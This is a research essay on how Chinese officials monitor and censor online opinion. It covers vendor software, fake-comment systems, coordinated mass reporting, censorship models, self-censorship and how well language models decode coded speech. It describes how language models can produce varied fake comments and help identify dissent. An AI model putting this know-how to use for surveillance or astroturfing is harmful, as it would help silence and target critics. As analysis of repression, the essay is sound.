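Language models help by grouping complaints about the same problem, even when they are worded differently. Suppose a quarter of the complaints mention tea, a quarter mention rust, a quarter say "brown water" and the rest only show a picture of a bathtub. If a program counts these as four topics, the number of complaints has to double twice more before any topic sets off the alarm, which takes almost four hours at the hospital's pace. A model that groups them as one topic avoids that delay.

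Real scandals spread less smoothly than this. In the hospital case, 124 influential accounts passed the story on, and more than 20 newspapers followed. Buyers know that a few accounts matter more than the rest. The disease control centre in Tianjin, for example, wanted to follow 5,000 "sensitive" accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. But the arithmetic helps explain why offices prefer to catch posts early, since a staff of seven can do very little once a topic is spreading fast. The officer who described the hospital scandal said of such stories that "we always prefer muting it before it gets any attention".

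### The alert and the report

In 2018, one government buyer wanted software that would send an alert when people reposted something in large numbers, a sensitive keyword appeared, an influential account posted, or something appeared on a website with a history of trouble. The buyer also wanted date-based alerts, with closer monitoring around dates such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Alerts go out by phone, text message, email or chat app. A propaganda department in Liucheng, a county in Guangxi, wanted an alert within 15 minutes whenever something matched its blacklist.

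In District T, staff still decide what an alert means. Every morning they open the software, read the posts it has highlighted and forward the ones that seem to need action. A language model could do more of this work, for instance by generating an explanation for each flag or grading how serious each post is. Grading would be difficult for people too. A 2014 article in a Chinese journal proposed four levels that are hard to tell apart: ordinary serious, relatively serious, fairly serious and particularly serious.

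The office then writes up what it has found, because the district's superiors expect hourly reports and daily summaries. Public Opinion Assistant produces these automatically in the style of official documents, so staff can send them on almost unchanged. Eefung, a company in Changsha, advertises that its report-writing tool makes analysts more than ten times as fast. Language models need less adaptation for this step than for any other, since summarising text in a set style is among the things they do best.

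Monitoring reports can contain advice as well as numbers, and at least one vendor was prepared to tell the central government that people were furious. On 7 February 2020, hours after the death of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police had punished for warning about COVID-19, a company called Warming High-Tech drafted a special report for "relevant central authorities". The company described the public's grief and indignation and urged officials to respond promptly to people's demands, give more support to the affected regions and acknowledge what Li had done. It also advised them to find and shut down rumours and anything posted with bad intent by foreign forces.

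### Fix, answer, flood, delete or send the police

What happens to the tea post now depends partly on what District T's internet office can do. The office cannot repair a water main, but it borrows staff from other departments who sometimes know whom to call. Zhang and colleagues found that the office may deal with repeated complaints offline, such as those about a polluted river or a noisy neighbourhood, either by solving the problem or by persuading the person to keep quiet.

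An office can also reply to a complaint in public or bury it under other comments. In 2019, Beijing's high court sought to buy a system with 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 accounts on other sites, able to publish 5,000 posts an hour. The accounts were to look as if they belonged to people in 40 cities. Court employees would write the comments, and software would grade them. A comment of three characters or fewer would receive no points, and one containing words that hinted at organised commenting would lose six.

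Automated commenting systems have always struggled to produce comments varied enough to pass as the work of many people. Liucheng's planned software had to draw on a library of prepared comments and screen out any that were too similar. A language model removes this problem because it can write a thousand different comments responding to the same post. However, Ohlberg found that people still ran most commenting systems in early 2026, while software assigned the tasks and kept score. Fully automatic systems seemed to be mainly in testing. China may need them less at home, where the Communist Youth League alone can call on some 20 million part-time volunteers.

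Deleting a post is harder than outsiders tend to assume. Even the national tax administration had to ask a central party commission for help removing posts. District T's office has no authority over the platforms, so its staff press the "report" button like any other user. They do it so often that the platforms no longer take reports from their accounts seriously. When Zhang and colleagues arrived for their fieldwork, the staff were delighted because they wanted to use the researchers' phones, which had fresh accounts.

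The office's solution is a chat group of about 100 people, nicknamed the Cavalry Team, most of them young civil servants on unpaid loan from other departments. They all report the same post within a few minutes, which tends to make the platform remove it without much review, almost regardless of the reason they give. Friends and relatives sometimes help. One weekly summary listed 301 targeted posts, of which 286 disappeared.

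*Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) draws on more than 3,000 procurement documents and a dozen interviews to argue that outsourcing gives the state the technical precision to let some discussion continue while stopping the rest. This is difficult to square with what Zhang and colleagues saw in District T, where officials spent most of their time on posts such as videos of teenagers smoking at school and newlyweds complaining about house prices. The software may well have been precise in finding posts that mentioned the district, but the office then tried to remove nearly anything unflattering. Ong's evidence is broader and more recent, while Zhang and colleagues watched people work. Both accounts are probably right, with precision depending on the customer, since a central ministry can buy the capacity to be selective while nervous district officials can use similar tools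 to delete even jokes.

The platforms also censor content themselves, mostly with AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes systems that scan huge volumes of material and remove banned content within seconds. People handle the doubtful cases. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, companies wanted reviewers with "political acumen" and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is below the average wage in big cities. Reviewers also tell engineers what the software got wrong, so they are gradually training it to work with less human review. Models have improved a lot since those advertisements appeared, so people probably do a smaller share of the work now.

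Finally, the police respond to what people post. In June 2022 a man named Chen complained on the messaging app WeChat about a parking ticket and called traffic officers "simple-minded". The complaint brought him to the authorities' attention, according to AFP's *'Watched the whole time'* (2022). Posts on more serious subjects can lead to arrest. After deadly floods and mudslides in Tibet in 2026, censors blocked reporting and posts about the disaster, according to the Civicus Monitor, and police arrested several people for their posts. It is not known whether software, a human censor or an informer found them.

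### What language models are known to do

Much of what people believe about this industry comes from sales material and procurement notices. A procurement notice proves that an office wanted a product, and an award notice proves that it chose a supplier, but neither proves that the product worked. ChinaFile found its notices by keyword search, so it may have missed purchases described in other terms. The fieldwork in District T is much better evidence of use, but it covers only one office, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

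Chinese local governments took up language models quickly after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments using the company's models by early March. These governments used the models mainly for services such as chatbots and complaint hotlines. The Guangzhou government said that DeepSeek and other new technologies had cut waiting times on its hotline by 43%. Changsha went further in its launch announcement, claiming that its version could identify risks and improve early warning in public safety incidents.

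Thome found no evidence at the time that the state was using DeepSeek for surveillance. By October 2025 the same publisher, the Jamestown Foundation, was reporting on DeepSeek's use in military and public security systems. Several opinion monitoring companies, including GoLaxy, which is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say DeepSeek has made their products more effective. This is plausible because the models suit the work well, but the companies have a commercial interest in saying so.

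The best evidence of actual use comes from Anthropic, an American company. In September 2026 it reported disrupting a suspected Chinese operation, aligned with the government, that had been using its Claude models since December 2025. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises the findings. The operators used Claude to write dossiers on individuals, "clue reports" for investigations and daily situation reports, and they monitored Weibo, WeChat, Douyin, Facebook and X. OpenAI had earlier reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

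Companies that run a model can see what people ask it to do, so these disclosures are much harder to dismiss than an advertisement. But the targets were people and groups such as Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exile groups, Falun Gong practitioners and organisers of Tiananmen commemorations. This is traditional intelligence work done faster, and it is closer to the Stasi's reports on opposition groups than to measuring public opinion in a province.

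Language models are weakest in the languages of some of the groups the party distrusts most. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian poorly. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to invest much in their languages, so the state is paying instead. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its stated aims is a "prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment in text, pictures, emoticons and video and issue early warnings. Ryan and colleagues report that such systems are in development and that some are already being tested. Companies still advertise for human censors who can read Tibetan and Uyghur.

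These regions are still under surveillance. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, based on more than 300,000 procurement records. But automated monitoring is probably less likely to catch a joke about tap water in Tibetan than in Mandarin.

### Whose embarrassment?

Local officials buy monitoring that catches talk about local leaders, as the response to jokes about one mayor's clothes shows most clearly. The jokes didn't matter to the national regulator or the platforms, but the head of the city's publicity department telephoned District T and demanded immediate action. The director of the internet office apologised, told everyone to put all other work aside, and asked for figures within half an hour on where the jokes were appearing and what kind they were. Zhang and colleagues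 found that staff gave priority to rumours about local leaders and sometimes handled them more urgently than scandals about national leaders.

Local officials behave like this because complaints can damage their careers and they compete for promotion with officials in neighbouring districts. Liucheng's system was also meant to rank the county's departments by how favourably people spoke of them. Staff in District T most fear that a superior will notice something they missed. If an alarm rings in their office first, they have time to deal with the post before other officials see it.

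The centre, by contrast, wants to know which mayors are incompetent and which districts have brown water, and an effective local office removes that information. How much is lost depends on timing. District T's team tries to report a post within five to ten minutes of its appearance. A provincial or national crawler that visits every minute would already have a copy, but deletion would still prevent the 5,000 messages that people would have written if the post had stayed up. The centre would see one odd joke about tea and could not tell whether the problem behind it affected a single building or half the city.

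The centre has ways to bypass local officials. Higher-level internet offices do their own monitoring, which is why District T is so anxious about being caught out. Private vendors are outside local patronage networks, and the China scholar Rogier Creemers, cited by ChinaFile, thinks their data make it harder for local officials to deflect or ignore central demands. But vendors have to please their customers, and some contracts require them to keep negative findings strictly confidential.

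Language models could shift this balance, depending on who runs them. In October 2025 the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued guidelines on using large AI models in government. Of the 13 uses listed, one includes analysing how the public reacts to emergencies and another includes analysing public feedback and satisfaction to assess policies, though none is opinion monitoring as such. The guidelines give the models a supporting role and call for on-screen warnings about their limits.

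Under the guidelines, county governments and those below them should also, in principle, use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. The stated reasons are to avoid waste and protect security. A district's questions would therefore run on computers belonging to the city or the province. If a district office asked the model to summarise complaints about tap water, its superiors could find out by keeping and checking a record of queries. District officials who understood this might prefer to keep using a private vendor or avoid asking the model such questions.

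## How much criticism must a regime allow in order to learn from it?

When a district office gets a joke about brown tap water deleted, it protects the mayor and leaves the central government less informed, so Beijing has a reason to want such posts left up. But residents can read them too, and anyone who sees several hundred complaints about the same water learns that a protest might draw a crowd. A ruler who wants to learn from open criticism has to decide how much risk of protest to accept.

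### When a free press pays

Egorov and Sonin, together with the economist Sergei Guriev, argue that the decision depends partly on natural resources. Journalists expose lazy and corrupt officials, which gives the rest a reason to work harder, but a free press also makes revolt more likely. Suppose a ruler takes in $Y$ a year, better officials would add $e$, and a free press adds $\pi$ to the chance of losing everything. In this stripped-down version of the argument, freeing the press pays if

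$$(1-\pi)(Y+e) > Y.$$

If $Y$ is 100, $e$ is 10 and $\pi$ is 5%, the ruler expects 104.5 with a free press and 100 without one. If oil adds 200 a year, the ruler expects 294.5 with a free press and 300 without one, because the oil keeps flowing even if the officials are useless and the ruler has more to lose in a revolt. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen (2009) explains in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* that the three economists expect a resource-rich dictator to control officials with secret police rather than a free press.

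In Lorentzen's model, a central government lets journalists report bad news up to a limit and then stops them. It allows some reporting because it cannot see which local officials are corrupt. Corruption makes a community more likely to do badly, so when journalists report that a community is doing badly, the government punishes the officials responsible for it. It limits the reporting because discontented communities read the same news, and they revolt if enough others seem discontented too.

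Let $d$ be the share of communities that are discontented and $c$ the limit. The share that the public reads about is

$$r = \min(d, c).$$

Everybody knows exactly how bad things are when $r$ is below the limit, but when $r$ reaches the limit, they know only that $d$ is at least $c$.

Suppose $d$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, all discontented communities revolt together or not at all, and a revolt's chance of success equals the share of communities that join. A discontented community revolts if it puts that chance above 80%. With a free press, a revolt breaks out whenever $d$ is above 80%, which is 20% of the time. With a limit of 55%, a revolt never breaks out. People who see the reporting stop at 55% know that discontent may be much higher, but averaging over the possible levels, they put the chance of success just under 80%.

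A limit of 70% would be worse than no limit. Reporting would stop 30% of the time, and people would then estimate the chance of success at about 86% and revolt. They would revolt even when $d$ was 75%, a level at which an uncensored press would have kept them at home.

Censoring the news makes the government safer but less informed. If 90% of communities are discontented and journalists may report discontent in only 55% of all communities, about four in ten of the discontented places never make the news, and their officials go unpunished. Lorentzen assumes that a government that censors the news also does not know the true level of discontent. A government that could read what it censored would escape this trade-off, so the assumption matters a great deal for monitoring.

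Chinese practice in the 2000s resembled the model. Journalists understood the rule "swat flies but don't beat tigers", meaning that they could expose low-level officials but not national leaders. In 2000 a newspaper revealed that whole villages in Henan had caught HIV through faulty blood-donation procedures, often with the collusion of officials who profited. The Central Propaganda Department often let reporters investigate a scandal for a while and then ordered them to stop, as it did after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008. One editor told Lorentzen that the longer coverage went on, the more likely reporters were to move from the bare facts to the underlying causes. The pattern is suggestive, but slow reactions by the department would have looked much the same.

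Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, adds that the right amount of reporting depends on how tense society is. In an extension of the model, more information outside the government's control may lead it to allow the press less freedom. If people can already learn about each other's grievances online, the government can tolerate less reporting of them in newspapers.

Protest can serve the same purpose as investigative reporting. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) cites several scholars, including Lorentzen, who think autocrats may welcome small protests with narrow demands because they show which communities are discontented. A strike over unpaid wages also reveals a problem that money can fix. One Chinese sociologist estimated that China had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, a category that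 includes protests and riots, and the government survived all of them. Tolerating protest makes less sense when discontent is so widespread that one strike might set off another.

### What the censors deleted

Selective censorship means deleting some kinds of criticism while leaving others up. To find out which kinds Chinese censors deleted, King and colleagues built a system that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before a censor had read them. It then checked repeatedly which posts had disappeared. The researchers chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed more than 11 million posts.

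Censors removed about 13% of all posts, mostly within a day. The deletion rate varied surprisingly little with how politically sensitive a topic seemed beforehand, from 16% for the least sensitive topics to 24% for the most sensitive.

Timing and subject mattered much more. The researchers found 87 surges in discussion and identified the event behind each one. They classed an event as having collective action potential if it involved protest or crowds offline, concerned people who had organised protests before, or touched on the kind of nationalism that had led to street protests. During surges about such events, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It was 1 point lower during surges about government policy and 4 points lower during surges about other news.

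King and colleagues then compared posts that criticised the state with posts that supported it. In discussions of three events with collective action potential, censors deleted about 80% of each. In discussions of the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they deleted about 10% of each. Censors left up a tirade accusing the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, of greed and immorality, but they deleted a post about a bombing in Fuzhou whose author condemned the bomber and praised the state's efforts to compensate people whose homes it had demolished.

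After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the censors even deleted posts about salt, which people in Zhejiang were rushing to buy because of a rumour that its iodine protected against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it was moving crowds that the government did not control. King and colleagues conclude that Chinese people were "individually free but collectively in chains".

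This first study had two weaknesses. Critical and supportive posts might have differed in other ways, such as who wrote them, and some websites had removed posts before the researchers could copy them. The team therefore opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 different posts of its own between April and July 2013 (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014, *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*). Some posts were about known organisers or current protests, such as a village revolt over farmland taken for a golf course. Others were about matters such as traffic fines and a rental tax. For each subject, the team wrote posts for and against the government and assigned them to accounts at random.

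Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government made no clear difference, even when a post named Chinese leaders. Because the assignment was random, this is much stronger evidence that the subject caused the deletion than the first study provided.

### Did the government ask for it?

The Chinese government sometimes invites comments on a proposed policy, and deleting the replies would be odd. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in the 2013 study coincided with such campaigns. The study may therefore have mixed criticism that officials had requested with unsolicited criticism.

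A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 60 of every 100 critical posts about policy answer an official invitation, and censors delete 2% of those and 22% of the other 40. The overall deletion rate for criticism would be 10%, the same rate King and colleagues found for both praise and criticism. But censors would be deleting uninvited criticism more than twice as often as praise. Gueorguiev and Malesky conclude that the original claim should be more conservative, but they don't say it is wrong.

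The 2014 experiment answers part of this objection. Its topics included the investigation of a vice governor of Sichuan and a scandal involving a man called Li Tianyi, neither of which is a policy proposal that a ministry would put out for comment. Critical posts on these topics fared about as well as supportive ones. However, the researchers chose only topics that were already widely discussed, so they learned less about complaints that nobody else had raised.

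"Criticism" may also be too broad a category. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) reports a survey experiment in which about 60 media professionals tended to tolerate criticism of the government's performance but block challenges to the party's right to rule. King and colleagues, by contrast, found a post still online calling the party's talk of internal democracy an excuse for one-party rule. Shao's sample is small, and what people say they would block may differ from what they do block. But a ruler has good reason to treat the two kinds of criticism differently, because he can use a complaint about a hospital to run it better but can do nothing useful with a demand that he resign.

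Not every censor followed the national pattern. Staff in District T tried to remove almost anything unflattering, so local officials were probably undermining a policy that served the central government.

### A day's warning

Qin, Strömberg and Wu's *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017) examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions about protests and even more that explicitly alleged corruption.

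One study found that most protests could be predicted from Weibo posts one day ahead. A day is long enough to move police into a square or send an official to negotiate, but not to settle a dispute over land. Accusations of corruption predicted charges against specific individuals about a year in advance. Some of those charges may have resulted from investigators reading the posts, but this makes little difference to a ruler, who learns about the corrupt official either way.

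The millions of posts about protest are compatible with the 2013 study's finding that censors deleted 80% of what people wrote about collective action. That figure came from discussions of three events on blogs and forums, and the study left out microblogs such as Weibo. Even a very high deletion rate leaves many posts when the total runs to billions, and other users can repost a short message many times before a censor gets to it.

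In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, the same researchers (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) later studied a risk of this openness, which is that Weibo may help protests spread. Such spread is hard to measure because two cities may have strikes in the same week only because both depend on the same failing industry. The researchers used posts and reposts to measure how closely Weibo connected each pair of cities, and took advantage of the platform's rapid growth, which strengthened some connections much more than others. If protest spreads through Weibo, an event in one city should be followed by more events in the cities that Weibo has connected to it most closely.

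Despite strict censorship, social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017. It also made protest waves in many cities at once much more likely, and helped protest spread from one cause to another, such as from corruption to the environment.

An earlier version of the paper found that the effect was short-lived and mostly linked similar events, which should reassure the government somewhat. But people seemed to be reacting emotionally and coordinating tacitly, without making explicit plans or sharing tactics. A censor who deleted every call to gather would therefore still miss much of the danger. News of a strike elsewhere can be enough to spread protest, and the government wants that same news for itself.

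### The bargain after 2013

The studies of selective censorship describe a period that was already ending. *Lessons from China's Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression*, in The New Republic, describes the early 2010s as a time when activists could turn a small street protest into a national conversation on Weibo. In 2012 the feminist Li Maizi led a group that occupied a men's public toilet to demand more cubicles for women. The next day, two police officers treated her to a feast at a fancy restaurant and told her to stop protesting and posting. New buildings later had to include more toilets for women.

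By March 2015, Li was one of five feminists in detention. That summer, police interrogated or arrested more than 300 human rights lawyers. The number of active websites in China fell by about a third between 2017 and 2023, to 3.9 million. Much of this decline may have come from people moving to apps, but it also means fewer of the small local forums where King and colleagues collected their data.

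Exposing local officials is also risky, although in Lorentzen's model this is the kind of reporting a ruler should value most. In February 2026, police in Chengdu detained the investigative journalist Liu Hu and his colleague Wu Yingjiao over a report on WeChat. According to the China Media Project, the report alleged that local officials in Sichuan had broken an agreement with investors and seized control of a construction project's assets. The police announced charges of false accusation and illegal business operations. Liu was not silenced for good, since his account was publishing the results of a journalism prize within weeks, but other reporters will have noticed his detention.

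In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a two-month campaign against content that maliciously stirs up "negative emotions". Its targets included posts that set social groups against each other, spread panic, or express excessive pessimism, such as the claim that hard work or studying is useless. A graduate who writes that her degree was a waste of time is not organising anything and may not even be criticising the government, so under the rules that King and colleagues inferred, censors would have left her post alone. Her post would also be useful to a government worried about youth unemployment. The announcement signalled to platforms that pessimism alone could be a problem, though it does not show how many such posts they deleted.

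Xi Jinping told the Politburo on 28 November 2025 that the party could not govern over the long term if it failed to meet the challenge of the internet. The party's journal *Qiushi* published the speech a year later. That December, China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* (2026) collected reactions from Chinese internet users, most of whom seemed convinced that more crackdowns were coming. The headline quotes the view that the party would meet the challenge "by banning all online criticism". The comments are not a representative sample, because they were chosen by the editors of China Digital Times, a website that documents Chinese censorship.

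The speech is less sweeping than that. Xi wanted technology to stop harmful information from spreading exponentially and to keep inflammatory online behaviour from spilling offline. Both aims fit the idea that censors mainly fear crowds. But he also wanted platforms and independent creators to spread "positive energy", and a platform that takes this seriously has a reason to remove ordinary complaints too.

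People who cannot complain on Chinese platforms may turn to foreign ones. China Digital Times reports that since September 2026 there have been tighter controls on VPNs, the software people use to get past China's internet firewall. Universities and government departments have warned that using a VPN could count against applicants for postgraduate study or the civil service. Some institutions have bought systems that can identify users, decrypt their traffic and keep logs as evidence for the police.

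The old bargain has narrowed, but nobody has shown that it is over. That would take another study that copies millions of posts before censors can delete them, and the published evidence of that kind is more than ten years old.

### Who can read a deleted post?

A platform can still have a copy of a post that the public never sees. In the 2014 experiment, 66 of the 100 websites automatically held at least some posts for a censor to check before publication. They held 40% of everything the researchers submitted, and 63% of the held posts never appeared, so about a quarter of the submissions were visible only to the author and the website. The share was presumably much lower for ordinary posts, because the researchers were writing about politics.

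In 2013 a government would have struggled to use this material because censors read it one post at a time. A language model could now summarise all of it by district and subject. In Lorentzen's model, the government would then know $d$ while the public still saw no more than $c$. It could even set the limit at zero and punish every official whose community was discontented, with no extra risk of revolt. In principle, China's leaders could have this information without allowing public criticism, though it is unclear how much of what the platforms hold reaches them.

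The weakness of this plan is that someone still has to write the posts. Suppose a resident gains $A$ if neighbours read a complaint and $B$ if officials fix the problem. The chance that the post stays up is $v$, the chance of a repair is $h$, and $K$ is the trouble and danger of posting. The resident posts if

$$vA + hB > K.$$

Suppose a resident values an audience at $A = 3$ and a fix at $B = 10$, officials fix $h = 20\%$ of problems, and the burden of posting is $K = 4$. If posts stay up, posting is worth $3 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5$, which is more than 4, so the resident complains. If censors delete every post, posting is worth only 2, so the resident gives up. Officials would then have to fix more than 40% of problems to keep the complaints coming. If a few well-publicised arrests doubled $K$ to 8, officials would have to fix more than 80%.

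A government can do without public criticism if it is good enough at solving the problems people report. A complaints hotline works this way. Callers have no audience and call because they hope for a repair. But hotlines suit some subjects better than others. People will report a broken pipe to the city but are less likely to accuse the mayor of stealing the money for it.

A platform could also conceal the deletion by showing a post only to the person who wrote it. Authors would at first think their posts were public, but many would eventually notice that nobody replied. The government would also lose the replies, in which neighbours might have confirmed that their water was brown too or explained that the problem was limited to one old building.

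Complaints about the most dangerous subjects would probably disappear first, because $K$ is highest for them. Officials would still receive plenty of complaints about parking and noise, and might conclude that people felt free to speak. Dimitrov found that people in Eastern Europe who had lost trust in the state stopped complaining to it.

People's trust that they can criticise the government safely is much easier to lose than to win back. In the Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956–57, Mao Zedong invited people to criticise the party, which then punished hundreds of thousands of them as "rightists". If a government that had spent years deleting complaints announced that it wanted to hear them again, people would have to believe it before they told it anything useful.

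## Does AI give rulers a true picture of opinion?

Suppose 20% of a country's people are discontented and one in ten of them says so online. Software that reads every post would find 2% of the population complaining. A year later discontent has doubled to 40%, but the police have made some well-publicised arrests and only one discontented person in twenty still speaks up, so the software would again find 2%.

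If $d$ is the share of people who are discontented and $s$ is the share of those who say so, the software measures only the product,

$$m = d\,s.$$

Reading ten times as many posts makes the estimate of $m$ more precise but leaves $d$ as uncertain as before. The measured trend can even be the opposite of the real one. If the arrests had silenced all but one in forty discontented people, complaints would have fallen by half while discontent doubled.

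Self-censorship is common on Chinese social media. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports a survey in which 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to censoring themselves at least a little. Some wanted to avoid having a post deleted, others to avoid a police summons. They were more careful when reposting than when commenting, so software that counts reposts to measure how far anger has spread may underestimate it. The 90.4% is not an estimate of $s$, though, because it includes anyone who has ever decided against making a rude remark.

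To tell the two cases apart, a ruler needs evidence about $d$ that fear does not distort. Survey researchers try to get such evidence with a list experiment. They show a random half of respondents three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus "I am dissatisfied with the government". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40% of people are dissatisfied, and the answers seldom reveal who they are. With 2,000 people in each half, the result would usually be within about six percentage points of the truth, which is enough to tell 20% from 40%.

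The method fails if respondents don't believe it protects them, but it needs only a few thousand people and no AI. Autocracies could add it to the secret opinion polls they already run, which the political scientist Henry Farrell mentions in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023).

The posts themselves contain a weaker clue. People can safely complain about potholes almost anywhere, so if those complaints hold steady while complaints about the mayor nearly stop, fear has probably risen. A ruler who saw this would have reason to distrust the 2%, but still wouldn't know the right figure.

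### The authoritarian data problem

The example assumes that the software understands every post. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression also makes AI worse at understanding posts, because censorship and fear remove from the data the speech an AI system must learn to recognise. Yang and Roberts (2023) describe this in their essay "The Authoritarian Data Problem".

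Yang tested the idea on 10 million Weibo posts. According to Farrell's account, he scored them with a political sensitivity model from a real Chinese social media company, which Farrell does not name. Such models estimate how politically risky a post is so that the platform can decide what to remove. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, and that the loss was larger during political crises. An earlier abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2023), explains that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis, and the model has had little chance to learn them.

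Suppose there are ten kinds of forbidden complaint, and in quiet times people dare to write only four of them. Suppose also that a model trained on their posts catches 90% of complaints of those four kinds and, through luck and their resemblance to the first four, 30% of the other six. In a quiet month, it catches about 90% of forbidden posts. If half the forbidden posts in a crisis are of the other six kinds, it catches only 60%. Training it on ten times as many posts from quiet months would hardly help, because they would contain the same four kinds.

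When Yang looked for a remedy, he likewise found that more data from the censored Chinese internet barely improved the model's accuracy, while Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved it significantly. In the invented example, if foreign posts covered half of the unfamiliar complaints, the model would catch 75% in a crisis instead of 60%. Yang concluded in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that open debate in democracies could make censorship elsewhere more efficient.

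In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful that foreign posts can correct the bias. He points out that people on Weibo and WeChat use slang and coded phrases that may not resemble what people write on Twitter. He also cites simulations in which the added data did not make up for the bias in the rest. This is compatible with Yang's result if foreign posts narrow the gap without closing it. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that they don't give censors new examples of coded language.

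Farrell's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The size matters because a model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 90% in a crisis would still be very effective at censorship.

A censor needs to find every forbidden post, but a ruler who only wants to measure opinion can correct for missed posts if the miss rate is known. If the software always catches 90% of hostile posts, the ruler can divide the count by 0.9. The correction fails when the rate changes without anyone noticing. If 10,000 hostile posts appear during a crisis and the software finds only 6,000, dividing by 0.9 gives 6,667, and the ruler underestimates the total by a third.

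But $s$ rises in a crisis, because people who kept quiet for years start to talk. Software that could handle the unfamiliar posts would then give a much truer picture than in normal times, but the ruler would have less time to use it.

### Can newer models read what older ones missed?

Yang's early results predate today's language models, which may read coded speech far better. They have also learned from text from all over the world, so they come with some of the foreign data that helped in Yang's experiment. (Perhaps less of it in Chinese than one might expect. Yang notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries to Chinese Wikipedia's 1.3 million.)

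Chinese speakers can easily disguise what they write because so many Chinese words sound alike. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, all of which replaced words with similar-sounding characters, letters or numbers. Half of the comments were offensive. One literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy" when spoken. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score and caught 54% of the offensive comments. GPT-4o caught 44%, but only 37% when asked to reason step by step, because it focused on the literal meaning. It caught 50% when given a phonetic transcription alongside the original.

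Half a year later, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested models on Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. The title comes from a diner who hid a bad review in a pun. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the reviews that contained coded language, though a third of the reviews it flagged contained none. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% and raised fewer false alarms. This test and the earlier one used different material, so the difference between 54% and 92% does not measure progress.

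Other researchers have found simple ways to improve on such results. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave three models instructions containing a better list of the ways people disguise meaning. All three became better at spotting coded posts on TikTok and Bluesky, and the same list also worked best on 800 Chinese reviews. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) recover hidden insults without additional training by matching text against a map of Chinese sound-alikes.

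None of this material is political, and people hiding from the police may disguise their meaning more inventively than people insulting a restaurant. But most of the tested models are small or old by now, and today's best ones probably miss much less. Coded speech also can't become too complicated, because friends still have to understand it. A new symbol may still go undetected for a while, as with the blank sheets of 2022, which had no text for a filter to detect. A model that can interpret images would presumably connect blank paper with protest after a few examples, but it might miss the first day of a protest, which may be the day that matters.

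Yang wrote in 2024 that changes to algorithms, computing power or the volume of data would not be enough to solve the authoritarian data problem. That seems right about people who stay silent, but it may be too pessimistic about people who write in coded language. A better model recovers more of what people wrote and so measures $m$ more accurately, but it still cannot count people who wrote nothing.

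### What a commercial censor does well

A more recent study suggests that accuracy may be the wrong thing to look for. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. They compared its decisions with those of human censors, measured how much disguised keywords disrupted it, and tested whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats.

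The system's decisions differed notably from the human ones. Cao and colleagues argue that its main strength is profiling users and sorting content on a large scale, which complements other ways of controlling information in China.

Human censors may be responsible for part of the gap between their judgments and an AI system's. They have their own habits and bosses, as the staff of District T did, so a system that agreed with them would not necessarily understand public opinion. China also has many human censors. The Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) counts more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements there between 2015 and 2022.

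A ruler can use profiling to find out who is complaining, which helps the police, and sorting to find out what the complaints are about, which helps the water department. Neither helps much with estimating how many people are discontented, because a discontented person who has never posted about politics has a profile that looks the same as a contented person's.

### A model that has learned the propaganda

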